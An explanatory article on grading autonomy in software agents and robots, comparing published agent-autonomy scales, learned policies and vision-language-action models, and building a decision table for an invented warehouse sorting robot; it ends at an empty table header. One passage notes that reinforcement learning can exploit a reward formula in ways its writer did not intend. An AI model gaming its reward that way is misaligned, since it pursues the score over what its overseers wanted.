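# Levels of autonomy in robots and the division of control between programmers and learned policies

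## The autonomy scales for software agents, and the parts of a robot

Robot autonomy is a robot's capacity to perceive its surroundings and act toward its goals without direct guidance from a person. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, defines it roughly this way and distinguishes it from automation, where engineers foresee the variations a machine will meet and prepare the responses in advance. A welding robot on a production line is automated, because its designers arranged the factory so that it would meet few surprises. A delivery robot travels on pavements that nobody has arranged for it, so it has to get round a parked bicycle by itself.

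Many robots combine decisions that programmers wrote in advance with decisions that a trained model makes while the robot runs. Anyone who grades such a robot, or judges an argument that it is safe, therefore starts by asking which decisions are which. Researchers have addressed this question most directly for software agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM, a model trained on text that produces text) picks actions such as searching the web or sending a message. Scales for robots and vehicles also exist, but they mostly grade how much of the work the driver or operator does.

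### Grading by what the developer left open

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels, adapted from a table that Roucher, Noyan and Wolf published in December 2024 with smolagents, a library for building agents from the AI company Hugging Face. Each level has a one-line code pattern and an entry in a column headed "Who's in Control?".

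| Level | Code pattern | Who's in control? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Human |
| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | System: when. Human: how functions are done |
| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | System: how. Human: what functions are done |
| Multi-step agent | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | System: which to do, when, how. Human: what functions exist |
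| Fully autonomous agent | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | System |

*What are agents?*, Hugging Face's current guide to smolagents, uses the example of a website that sells surfing trips, which illustrates how the rows differ. As a simple processor, the site passes a customer's question to the model and prints the answer, and the program's next step is the same whatever the answer contains. As a router, it uses the model's output to choose between two branches written by the developer, a search of the knowledge base and a contact form for the sales team. With a tool call, the model chooses a function from the developer's list and fills in the arguments, such as the beach and date for a weather forecast.

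One customer can arrive on Monday but has forgotten her passport, may be delayed until Wednesday, and wants to surf on Tuesday with cancellation insurance. Hugging Face proposes handling her request with a multi-step agent that has access to forecasts, travel distances, staff availability and the knowledge base. The program keeps a memory that begins with the customer's request. On each pass, the model reads the memory and names an action, and the program executes the action and adds the result to the memory. The loop continues until the model's output ends it. At the top level of the scale, the model writes new code and the program runs it, so the agent isn't limited to functions the developer listed. Only the two-branch site and the multi-step agent are Hugging Face's own examples, and in its two-branch version the customer picks the branch. The other versions were added here to fill in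 the remaining rows. If two fixed branches are enough for every customer, Hugging Face advises coding the whole workflow without a model.

The code pattern in the tool-call row shows the model choosing the tool, yet the control column assigns "what functions are done" to the human. These entries are consistent only if the human sets the list of available tools and the model picks from it, so a grader does well to record both the list and the choice.

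Sources also disagree about what belongs at the highest level. The version of the table in Hugging Face's agents course has no code-writing level and gives its highest mark to multi-step agents and to systems in which one agent can start another. The smolagents guide includes a level for agents that act by writing code, and recommends the practice because code is easier to combine and reuse than a list of tool names. Mitchell and colleagues treat several agents working together as a combination of levels, and reserve the top level for code-writing alone. Their introduction defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", a condition that is missing from their table. An agent that writes its own scripts but runs them in a sealed environment with no network access would be at the top level according to the table's code pattern, but probably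 below it according to the definition. The definition is the better guide because Mitchell and colleagues are worried about the loss of limits that a developer can enforce.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, users provide less input and developers write less code as the level rises. Both decrease together on the surfing site, but a design can also reduce the control of one group without changing the other's. The control column uses "human" for both the developer who writes the functions and the user who makes the request.

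### Grading by what the user still does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays. It illustrates them with a single agent whose model, tools and task stay the same at every level. The agent can operate a computer's interface, browse the web, execute code and write documents. Its user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

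At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the work and opens the browser and later the code editor, while the agent suggests search queries or code completions and acts only with her request or approval. At level 2 she is a collaborator who divides up a shared plan with the agent and can edit its work or take it over at any moment. At level 3 she is a consultant who can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over the work herself. At level 4 she is an approver. The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as using her login, and she can specify beforehand which actions need her consent. At level 5 she is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch.

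"Operator" here names only the most hands-on role. In robotics it commonly means the person who directs, supervises or remotely drives the robot while it is in use, however much or little they do. The term has this wider meaning from here on.

The scale depends on distinguishing three properties that people often confuse. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers designed an agent to operate without user involvement. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and in practice the agent's tools limit it. Capability is how well the agent performs, which benchmarks measure. An agent that can call only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it does many sums in the background with nobody watching. A very capable agent with many tools has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action. On this view,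 autonomy is a design decision and does not automatically increase as models improve.

The same research agent can change level on one scale and not the other. In its observer version, it writes and runs its own analysis code, which matches the code pattern of the highest level in the table of Mitchell and colleagues. If the developer requires it to ask before it logs in anywhere or settles the format of the report, the user becomes an approver and the agent drops from 5 to 4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues. If it must also seek the user's views on the plan and the choice of sources, it drops to 3. Its place in the other table stays the same in both cases, because it still writes and runs the same code. The calculator agent ranks high on the scale of Feng and colleagues because no user is involved, but lower in the table of Mitchell and colleagues because a developer wrote the only function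 it can call. There it is a tool call, or a multi-step agent if the model also controls when to continue. Neither paper grades agents on the other's scale; these placements come from applying each set of definitions as written.

What the developer left open and how involved the user is are different facts about a system, and one number cannot express both. The difference also affects how a grader can measure them. Some researchers have proposed estimating autonomy by inspecting an agent's code. Feng and colleagues accept this as an easy preliminary check, but object that it misses how agent and user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation" instead, which runs the agent on benchmark tasks with no help, then allows approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches a set success rate. The agent is graded by the help it needed. This fits poorly with their own definition,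 which is about how the developer built the agent. An agent that completes the tasks when nobody answers its questions would count as level 5 even if its developer built it to ask them.

They also propose that an outside body certify the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. A new tool or environment could void the certificate, because either can change when the agent involves its user.

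### Sensors, actuators and policies

A robot has parts that neither scale includes. Sensors, such as cameras, laser scanners, satellite positioning, gyroscopes and feedback from the motors, produce data about the physical world. Actuators, often electric motors, turn commands into force and motion. A control loop connects the two by repeatedly reading the sensors, computing a command and sending it to the actuators. Its rate is the number of passes per second, measured in hertz (Hz).

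Robots run several loops at once. Gammelli and colleagues give typical figures for a four-rotor drone. Object detection processes about 30 camera frames a second, while the three-dimensional map updates only about twice a second. A trajectory generator produces a new path about 10 times a second, and the flight controller that follows the path runs about 200 times a second, using motion measurements that may arrive 1,000 times a second. At these rates, the flight controller sends about 20 commands for every new path and 100 for every map update. No person can approve individual commands at that speed, so the approver role that Feng and colleagues describe can cover a robot's tasks but not its motor commands.

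The rule inside a control loop is a policy. Formally it is a function $\pi$ that takes the robot's state $x$ at time $t$ and returns a command:

$$u(t) = \pi(x(t), t)$$

When the robot cannot measure its full state, the function takes the sensor readings instead. A programmer can write such a function by hand. Picture a cart on a frictionless track whose command sets its acceleration. The rule $u = -k_p x_1 - k_d x_2$ pushes the cart back toward a mark in proportion to its distance $x_1$ from the mark, and damps it in proportion to its velocity $x_2$. The programmer picks the two gains, $k_p$ and $k_d$. Nobody wrote down the individual commands, but the behaviour is open to proof. The eigenvalues of the system,

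$$\lambda = -\frac{k_d}{2} \pm \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{k_d^2 - 4k_p},$$

have negative real parts whenever both gains are positive, and in the model the cart then settles at the mark from any starting point.

A learned policy is the same kind of function, but training sets its parameters, $\theta$. It is a model, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions without a hand-written rule for each case. An engineer usually has no short formula, like the one for the cart, to work out what the policy will do in every situation.

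Engineers train policies mainly by demonstration or by reward. In training by demonstration, an expert performs the task, and the recording yields pairs of states and actions, $(x_i, u_i)$. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which adjusts $\theta$ until the policy's output for each recorded state lies close to the expert's action, for instance by minimising the mean squared error

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(x_i) - u_i \rVert^2.$$

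In use, a small error takes the robot to a state slightly different from those in the recordings. The policy does a little worse there, and the errors build up until the robot is in situations that no demonstrator showed it. Gammelli and colleagues call this mismatch between the training data and the situations the robot meets in use covariate shift. One remedy is an algorithm named DAgger, in which the robot runs its current policy, the expert supplies the right action for the states it reached, and the policy is trained again with these examples added to the data.

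Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, starts from a function $R(x,u)$ that scores each action in each state. The algorithm then searches, by trial and error, for the policy with the highest expected total score,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(x_t, u_t)\Big],$$

where a factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Nobody has to demonstrate anything, but somebody has to put their preferences into a formula, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that the search can exploit the formula in ways its writer did not want. It also needs a great many trials, some of which may be unsafe on a physical robot, so a good simulator helps a lot.

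With either method, people shape the policy but do not choose the robot's individual motions. A demonstrator supplies examples or a programmer supplies a reward, and the trained policy then produces each motor command.

The planner is the component that chooses which task or step comes next, such as fetching a cup and then wiping the table. It may be a program with a written transition for every case, or a language model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot motions. Gammelli and colleagues connect VLAs with a shift toward end-to-end designs, which blur the boundaries between perception, planning and control, but they maintain that the robot must still do all three in some form. A VLA may produce every movement of an arm while a programmed planner gives it instructions one at a time. In another robot,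 hand-written controllers may do all the moving after a language model chooses the tasks.

A safety function is a function whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. The usual example is stopping when a person comes near. Any grading of autonomy should consider safety functions separately, because the rule that stops the arm and the policy that moves it can have quite different origins.

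### Three holders of control, and the case against ceding it

Control authority is the power to make a given decision for the robot. The table of Mitchell and colleagues divides it between "human" and "system", but a robot needs a finer division, into programmer, learned policy and operator. The programmer is whoever writes the robot's explicit code, rules and limits before it runs. The learned policy makes the decisions left to training. A language model used as a planner is grouped with it, since no written rule fixes the model's choices. The operator makes decisions during use, by giving an instruction, steering, consenting or pressing stop. Because authority is divided decision by decision, one robot can match several of the software levels at once, depending on which decision a grader looks at.

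Mitchell and colleagues argue from their scale that the more control a user cedes to an agent, the greater the risk to people, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all. On safety, they reason that guardrails cover what people had in mind when they wrote them, while an agent with more freedom can create more processes outside that scope. On security, they distinguish the top level from the first four, where developers control the code an agent can reach and can, for example, block its communication with third parties. At the top level, the agent writes and runs new code, which can open breaches that its developers did not foresee.

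The evidence for this comes from a review by Mitchell and colleagues, who collected statements about agents from product material, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research. They sorted the claimed benefits and harms under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and reasoned about how more autonomy would affect each one. They concluded that safety, security and privacy risks grow with autonomy, while for assistance and efficiency the benefits may grow as well. They did not run agents at different levels and compare the harm, and they give no accident rates. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people caught the error by checking one warning system against another. The example is a good reason to keep a human check on catastrophic decisions, but it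 gives a grader little evidence about whether a tool-calling agent is more dangerous than a router.

Feng and colleagues share much of the worry, and think the risks of their level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they also suggest that risk may not rise steadily with autonomy. When information is too complex for users to follow, their interventions may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. And if an approver consents to everything with one click, an agent at level 4 may be about as risky as one at level 5.

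For robots, the thesis also doesn't specify who or what receives the control that a user gives up. The operator of a fully programmed welding robot may control none of its movements, having ceded that control to a programmer, whose code an engineer can inspect line by line. The operator of a VLA robot has ceded it to a trained network. Mitchell and colleagues' argument about guardrails and unforeseen actions applies to the VLA robot, but it gives no reason to think the welding robot would be safer if its operator steered it by hand.

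## Listing a robot's decisions and who makes each one

A programmer, a learned policy and an operator can each make some of a robot's decisions, so grading its autonomy begins with a list of the decisions and who makes each one. The list runs from the goal down to the command that a motor receives. Eight rows cover most robots that handle objects. No standard prescribes these rows, and a grader can split any row that turns out to involve two decision-makers.

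The example throughout is an invented robot, a wheeled machine with two arms that sorts returned goods in a warehouse. It takes items out of a crate on a bench, puts each one in a bin for restocking, repair or recycling, and drives full bins to a rack. Its operator opens parcels at the same bench, gives the robot orders and can reach its emergency stop.

| Decision | Question | At the returns bench |
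|---|---|---|
| Goal | What should the robot achieve? | Sort this crate |
| Order of tasks | What comes next? | Empty the crate, then take the full bin away |
| Choice of skill | Which behaviour does that? | Pick up, turn over, place |
| Parameters | Which object, and where? | The kettle, into the repair bin |
| Path of the arm | Which way does the hand travel? | Over the crate's edge, clear of the worker |
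| Joint command | What should each joint do now? | Elbow to 41 degrees |
| Stop or retry | Is the step finished, failed or worth repeating? | The kettle slipped, so grasp it again |
| Emergency stop | What halts the robot when someone could get hurt? | The worker reaches into the crate |

A component makes a decision if changing only its output would change that decision. If one party writes the options and another picks among them, as with a software agent's tools, the row for that decision needs both names.

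### Planners over written skills

The traditional arrangement is a programmed sequence that gets its information from learned perception. Khan, Waheed and Moon (2025), in *Foundation Model Driven Robotics*, describe its usual parts: a neural network that detects objects, a symbolic planner that orders the actions and a PID controller that moves the motors. (PID stands for proportional-integral-derivative. It is the rule for the cart on its track plus a term for accumulated error.)

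Each pass starts with a camera image. The detector outputs a label and a position, and the program looks up the step its rules assign to them. A path planner computes a route to the position, and the controller corrects the difference between the measured and desired joint angles. The programmer makes nearly every decision in this list, but the detector supplies the label and position the program uses.

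*Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) dates the first use of large pretrained vision and language networks in hand-engineered robot pipelines to 2018–2021. The networks recognised objects and translated spoken requests into symbolic goals, while the pipeline still determined the robot's behaviour. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, most robots still run pre-programmed routines or have a person driving them remotely.

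SayCan, a 2022 Google system, used a language model to help decide the order of tasks. Asked to clean up a spilled drink, a language model can produce a sensible list of steps, but some may be beyond the robot. Khan and colleagues explain that SayCan therefore pairs two models. The language model proposes an action, such as picking up the sponge, and an affordance model, trained on what this robot can do, estimates the chance that the action would succeed in the current situation. The robot then carries out a feasible step. Learned components therefore choose the skills and their order, but only from a list that people wrote. That list specifies only the skills' names. Each skill may be carried out by a hand-written controller or another trained network, so a grader has to fill in the path and joint-command rows separately.

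In Code as Policies, published in 2023, the language model writes a program instead of naming a skill. The model receives the instruction and a description of the available functions, then writes code that calls them, and the robot runs it. Because the code can contain loops, conditions and arithmetic, the model can decide how often to retry, or that "a bit to the left" means ten centimetres. The programmer still decides what happens inside the functions, often including the path and the joint command. VoxPoser, another code-writing system, needs no ready-made movements. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models for robots, describes how VoxPoser's generated code builds a three-dimensional map of values that guides a conventional trajectory planner. The model and the programmer share control of the path, since the model shapes the map and the programmer's planner searches it.

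The kind of message passed between two layers affects how easily a grader can check them. *Physical AI* distinguishes skill names, which invoke predefined behaviours, from programs, sentences, geometric targets and latent features, which are vectors of numbers inside a network. An engineer can check a skill name against a list and a target position against a boundary. A person can read and correct a sentence, though the sentence does not determine the exact motion that will follow. Latent features are the hardest to inspect because they have no agreed meaning outside the network.

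### Policies that output motions

RT-2, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, removed the written skills. A language model produces text as tokens, small units from a fixed vocabulary. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats RT-2 as a milestone because it extended the output of a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to include tokens that stand for robot actions. Its predecessor, RT-1, already predicted actions as discrete values, and RT-2 added knowledge learned from images and text on the internet.

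OpenVLA, a later model of the same type, shows the steps. It takes the current camera image $o_t$ and an instruction $c$, and generates seven action tokens $s_1,\dots,s_7$ one after another, each depending on those before it:

$$p_\theta(s \mid o_t, c) = \prod_{j=1}^{7} p_\theta(s_j \mid o_t, c, s_{<j}).$$

A fixed decoder converts the tokens into a seven-number command for the arm. Hong and Ren (2026), in *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation*, use this example to separate a model's output from the step that turns it into an executed action. That step may only decode, as in OpenVLA, or it may also select, schedule and smooth actions. Both parts determine what the robot does, so a grader who inspects only the network will miss settings that a programmer chose, such as how many of the predicted actions the robot executes before the model runs again.

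Newer VLAs usually predict a chunk, a short series of future actions, in one go. π0.5, which the American company Physical Intelligence released in April 2025, works this way on a robot much like the one at the returns bench. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested it on wheeled machines with two six-jointed arms, a torso lift and four cameras. Given a goal $\ell$ such as cleaning a kitchen, the model first writes a subtask $\hat\ell$, for example picking up the plate. It then generates a chunk of actions for that subtask:

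$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}, \hat\ell \mid o_t, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell \mid o_t, \ell).$$

The first factor on the right contains the subtask but not the goal, so the goal affects the arms only through the text of the subtask, which engineers can log. One network decides the order of tasks, the skill, the parameters and the path. It also sets target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the wheels, 50 times a second. Simple controllers of the same form as the cart rule track these targets. Black and colleagues add no trajectory planning or collision detection, so no programmed component checks the path for obstacles.

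The company's *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) again puts these decisions in separate rows. Either a learned high-level policy or a person can supply the subtask. A second model can then generate pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, for example with the gripper on the fridge handle, and the VLA works toward them. Developers also choose whether the VLA commands joint angles or hand positions. If it commands hand positions, a programmed calculation converts them into joint angles. The same model can therefore have different decision tables on two robots, so the grader needs the configuration as well as the model's name.

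### A reasoning model above the VLA

Many humanoid robots now use one model to plan and another to move, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 already had a separate model for planning and estimating progress. In its successor, which appeared on 30 July 2026, the planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2. This model takes text, images, video and sound, but its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text as its only output, so it can't move a motor itself.

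In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), developers declare the robot's low-level controls to the planner as tools, each of which may be a VLA or a conventional programming interface. The planner watches the video feed, decides on the next step and calls a tool to do it. It keeps watching while the robot moves, then continues to the next step or repeats a failed one. In one demonstration, the planner fetches a snack with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, by calling Spot's interfaces for navigation and arm movement.

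This design leaves the stop-or-retry row largely to a learned model, whose published accuracy varies a lot with what it has to judge. When Hansen and Xu had the model sort video frames into five bands of progress, from just begun to nearly complete, it was right 57.4% of the time. It was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. These are the company's own figures. Confusing two neighbouring bands may do little harm, but a robot that mistakes a half-finished placement for a finished one will let go of the kettle too early.

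Hansen and Xu also report that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes when the area is clear. The learned model therefore belongs in the emergency-stop row, and the grader should list it separately from any switch or programmed rule that does the same job. Parada notes that Google DeepMind combines its models with traditional physical safety measures.

Another learned layer can sit below the VLA. *CLIFT* (2026) fine-tunes a smaller Gemini Robotics model on a humanoid, the Unitree G1. The VLA outputs joint angles for the arms and hands, a walking speed, and a turn. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, converts these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced. The arm's path and the joint commands therefore come from different learned policies.

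A robot's control layers run at different speeds because large models are slow. In HiRT, a system covered in *Physical AI*, a large vision-language model guides a smaller, faster policy. This design doubled the control frequency and raised success on tasks with moving objects from 48% to 75%, with little change on static tasks. Published control frequencies for recent systems vary widely.

| System | Commands | Updates from the layers above |
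|---|---|---|
| π0.5, on its developers' robots | 50 per second | New subtask less often than new actions |
| π0.7 | 50 per second, or 20 on one type of arm | New chunk after 15 or 25 commands; new goal pictures with each subtask or after 4 seconds |
| π0.5, retrained in a simulator | 20 per second | New chunk every second |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device, on the G1 | Not stated | New chunk every 1.6 seconds |
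| π0.5 on a small arm, with a separate reasoning model | 30 per second intended, 18.5–19.9 measured | New instruction takes effect with the next chunk |

The simulator figures come from *RoboQuest* (2026), and those for the small arm from *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026). A grader should ask for measured rates because they can differ from the intended ones. The small arm's developers intended ten actions to take a third of a second, but at the measured rate they take slightly more than half a second. For Gemini Robotics 2, neither Parada nor Hansen and Xu give the rate of either layer. Figure, which makes the Helix VLA for humanoids, has so far talked only about selling its hardware and software together, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*. An outside grader would probably need to get the rates from the manufacturer.

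### The returns robot in three variants

Variant A is programmed except for a trained detector that recognises items and judges their condition. In variant B, a language-model planner calls 20 programmed skills, such as picking up an item, turning it over or driving to the rack. Variant C uses the same planner, but the planner writes short instructions to a VLA, which sends 50 commands a second. All three have a red button that cuts power to the motors and a laser scanner that triggers the same cut-off when someone comes too close.

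| Decision | A: programmed | B: planner over 20 skills | C: planner over a VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Operator, from the programmer's menu | Operator, in her own words | Operator, in her own words |
| Order of tasks | Programmer | Planner | Planner |
| Choice of skill | Programmer | Planner, from the programmer's list | Planner writes the instruction; VLA turns it into behaviour |
| Parameters | Detector finds the item and judges its condition; programmer's rules assign the bin | Planner names item and bin; detector locates them | Planner names item and bin; VLA settles what it reaches for and where it grips |
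| Path of the arm | Programmer | Programmer | VLA |
| Joint command | Programmer | Programmer | VLA sets targets; programmed controllers track them |
| Stop or retry | Programmer | Programmer within a skill; planner between skills | Planner, within the programmer's time limit |
| Emergency stop | Operator's button; programmer's scanner rule | Same as A | Same as A |

Unlike in A, the learned policy in B chooses the order of tasks and which skill to use, but the arm still moves exactly as the programmers specified. In C, the policy also determines the motion.

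The operator, planner and VLA make very different numbers of decisions. Suppose one pick in variant C takes ten seconds and the VLA executes 25 commands from each chunk, which is one of π0.7's settings. During that pick, the planner issues one instruction, while the VLA computes 20 chunks and sends 500 commands. The operator may have given a single order for the whole crate.

The same setting explains why the emergency stop bypasses both models. A changed instruction may wait half a second until the VLA starts its next chunk, and π0.7's training allows for up to 240 milliseconds of computation before new commands reach the arm. In the worst case, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second would travel about 37 centimetres before it responded. This figure is calculated from published settings, not measured, and it leaves out the time the planner needs to notice the worker. *Bridging Frontier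 Reasoning and Robot Execution* similarly warns, about its small arm, that an interface that accepts new instructions is not by itself a tested way of interrupting a movement.

### Entries that are easy to get wrong

The planner might make the same call, `place("kettle", "repair")`, in variants B and C. In B the call runs a routine that an engineer can read, while in C it sends a sentence and a camera image to a network. A grader who stops at the call would credit the programmer with both movements. Commercial access to robot models makes this mistake easier, since Understanding Robots expects such services to take photos and other sensor data and return a list of actions, much like any other programming interface. The customer cannot examine the model's weights. The grader can avoid the mistake by tracing each call to a written rule or a trained network and listing whichever it reaches.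 The G1's balance controller is a reason to trace calls all the way to the motors.

A decision that looks programmed in the list can also depend on learned perception. In Variant A, the programmer wrote the rule that damaged goods go to the repair bin, and written code controls every movement. But if the detector's output changes from "intact" to "damaged", the kettle ends up in a different bin although nobody has changed the code. Psiris and colleagues remark that the hand-engineered pipeline determines behaviour, which is true of how this robot moves but less true of what happens to the goods. The programmer can regain some control over the decision, for instance with a rule that sends any item to the worker when the detector's confidence is below 80%. Identifying learned perception matters more for safety functions. If a camera network determined whether a person was present, the emergency-stop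 row would list both the network and the programmer who wrote the stopping rule.

People also influence a decision listed as learned by choosing the training data. For π0.5, Black and colleagues collected about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots doing chores in around 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, including other robots and the web. Staff labelled the subtasks by hand. For the second phase, the developers kept only robot episodes that succeeded and stayed under a set length, and added examples in which experts talked the robot through a job step by step. Leaving out the data from other robots made the model clearly worse at household tasks, and leaving out the web data made it worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of objects.

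The training objective is another such choice. *RoboQuest* retrained π0.5 with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{subtask}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}},$$

where the first term penalises wrong subtasks and the second penalises inaccurate motion. Somebody picked the 10, and with it how much weight training gives to motion against the choice of subtask.

π0.7 adds controls that developers can use after training. Its data include failures and clumsy attempts, and labels record each episode's speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time the developers request quality 5, no mistakes and the speed of the fastest 15% or so of recorded episodes. When Ai and colleagues trained a version without the labels, it completed fewer tasks per hour. The Decoder, in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*,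 reports that the company credits the training recipe, not the architecture, for what the model can do.

Rewards can influence a policy indirectly. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train an earlier model, π*0.6, to succeed more often and work faster. π0.7 then learned from recordings of that model at work. Any preferences built into the reward could therefore pass into π0.7 through the recordings, and a grader who asks only about π0.7's training objective will miss them.

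Training data can even weaken the operator's control. In Physical Intelligence's recordings of table clearing, rubbish always goes in the bin and dishes go in the tub. Ai and colleagues explain that a model trained on one fixed habit will often fail to follow an instruction to do something else in the same scene. When they tested this by asking for dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub, π0.7 followed the instruction much more often than earlier models. Similarly, if every demonstration at the returns bench puts kettles in the repair bin, the worker's order to restock one may have no effect, whatever is entered in the goal row. A grader should check the operator's entry by giving the robot instructions that contradict the recorded habit.

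Several organisations may share this indirect control. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets a company that deploys robots upload its own data and fine-tune a model that Physical Intelligence pretrained. Both companies then shape the arm's path through training, without either of them writing it directly.

Indirect control is weaker than control through a written rule. A programmer can point to the line of code that keeps variant B's arm away from the worker's side of the bench, whereas variant C's developers can only say that their demonstrators usually kept clear of it. An extra column headed "shaped by" can record the data, filters, rewards and run-time labels behind each learned entry, with the policy still listed as the holder. The column can also expose conflicts between these influences. For example, if variant C's developers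 kept only quick, successful episodes, which a length limit tends to select, they may have discarded recordings in which a careful demonstrator took the long way round the worker.

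## Assigning an autonomy level to a robot

A robot's decision table has eight rows, and a buyer or regulator will usually want something shorter. The obvious candidate is the software scale of Mitchell and colleagues, which grades an agent by how much of its program flow a model controls. Its levels describe code, so a grader must first match them to robot designs. The table below numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and suggests a robot for each. These pairings appear in no source and come from applying the software definitions as literally as possible.

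| Software level | What the model controls | Robot design |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple processor | Nothing in the program flow | A welding robot whose camera network scores each weld for a person to read, while the arm repeats the same path |
| 2. Router | Which written branch runs | A sorter that sends an item to the left or right belt according to a detector's label |
| 3. Tool call | Which function runs, and with what values | An arm that turns one spoken order into one programmed skill, such as `place("kettle", "repair")` |
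| 4. Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Variant B, whose planner calls skills from a list of 20 until the crate is empty |
| 5. Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | A robot whose language model writes its control programs, as in Code as Policies |

### Where the software levels stop fitting

The pairings work as long as every skill is a programmed routine. A robot might instead run a fixed program that moves the arm over a crate, calls a trained grasping network, carries the item to a conveyor and repeats. GraspVLA could be that network. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) reports that it handles changes in lighting, background, distracting objects and height, but can only grasp. The network determines every motion of the grasp, but its output never affects which step the program runs next, so a literal grader would put the robot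 at level 1, with the welding robot. A more generous grader might choose level 3, because Mitchell and colleagues describe a tool call as the model determining how functions are executed. Either way, the robot ranks below variant B, whose arm follows only paths that programmed code computes, even though the lower-ranked robot would expose someone at the bench to more unlisted motion.

The top level causes a different problem because it requires the model to create and run new code, which a VLA does not do. Variant C therefore gets a 4, the same as B, although a network produces all of its arm movements. Raising every VLA to level 5 would overstate their autonomy. Generated code can open a network connection or define a function for later use, while OpenVLA's output is always seven numbers for one arm. That output can move the arm in a way nobody foresaw, but it cannot give the model new connections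 or tools.

Code as Policies shows that writing code is a poor test of autonomy level, even for planners. *Towards Embodied Agentic AI* (Salimpour, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts it in the simplest of four classes, alongside systems that translate a user's request into a predefined command, because the programs it writes call a predefined set of functions. But on the software scale, it matches the code pattern of the highest level. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, better fits the concern of Mitchell and colleagues because it writes its own functions, evaluates them and stores them for future use, so its list of skills grows while it runs.

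Programmers also have less control over the effects of physical skills than over those of software functions. A function that writes a booking to a database normally either writes it or returns an error. The call `place("kettle", "repair")` may execute exactly as written while the kettle rolls off the edge of the bin, and the program will report success unless a sensor detects the fall. *Physical AI* notes that an action's effect may differ from its nominal prediction, so the robot has to check the resulting physical state as far as the task requires. Where the software table gives the human control over "what functions exist", someone grading a robot should read this as control over the commands and only part of their consequences.

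Many of those consequences are permanent. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes a scale, from A1 to A5, for how much autonomy an organisation allows its agents. At A3, agents carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, and people can interrupt and reverse what they do. Reversal is often impossible with a robot. In *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, an industry analysis, Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues (2025) remark that robots create value through actions that are "often irrecoverable". At the returns bench, the operator can move a misplaced kettle to the right bin, but she can't repair a glass that the robot has crushed. Variant B would stay at level 4 even if its programmers added a skill that feeds items into a shredder. Because no level on the software scale distinguishes irreversible actions, the grader should mark them next to the level.

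### Adapting the levels to one layer at a time

Two changes deal with most of these problems. The grader applies the levels to each layer of the robot separately, and replaces the top level's code-writing test with a test for any output that no programmer listed. These definitions adapt the scale of Mitchell and colleagues and are not part of the original.

| Level | What the learned component does on the layer |
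|---|---|
| 1 | It has no effect on the layer's decisions |
| 2 | It picks one of the branches that a programmer wrote |
| 3 | It picks a listed skill, or fills in a value from a range whose effects a programmer considered |
| 4 | It does this repeatedly, and decides what comes next and when to stop |
| 5 | It produces something nobody listed, such as a program, a free-form instruction or a motion |

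The rows of the decision table, except the goal, are grouped into four layers. The goal is left out because the operator sets it in all three variants. "Tasks" combines the order of tasks, the choice of skill, and stopping or retrying. "Targets" is the parameters row, "motion" combines the arm's path with the joint commands, and the emergency stop is the fourth layer. To avoid counting a decision twice, the grader enters it on the layer where it first arises. For example, if variant A's detector reports a different position, the arm will take a different path, but the detector's decision counts under targets because the program still computes the path.

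The table includes the three variants, the fixed program with a grasping network, and a version of B whose planner writes programs that call the 20 skills. Each robot's single grade is the highest of its layer grades.

| Robot | Tasks | Targets | Motion | Emergency stop | Single grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
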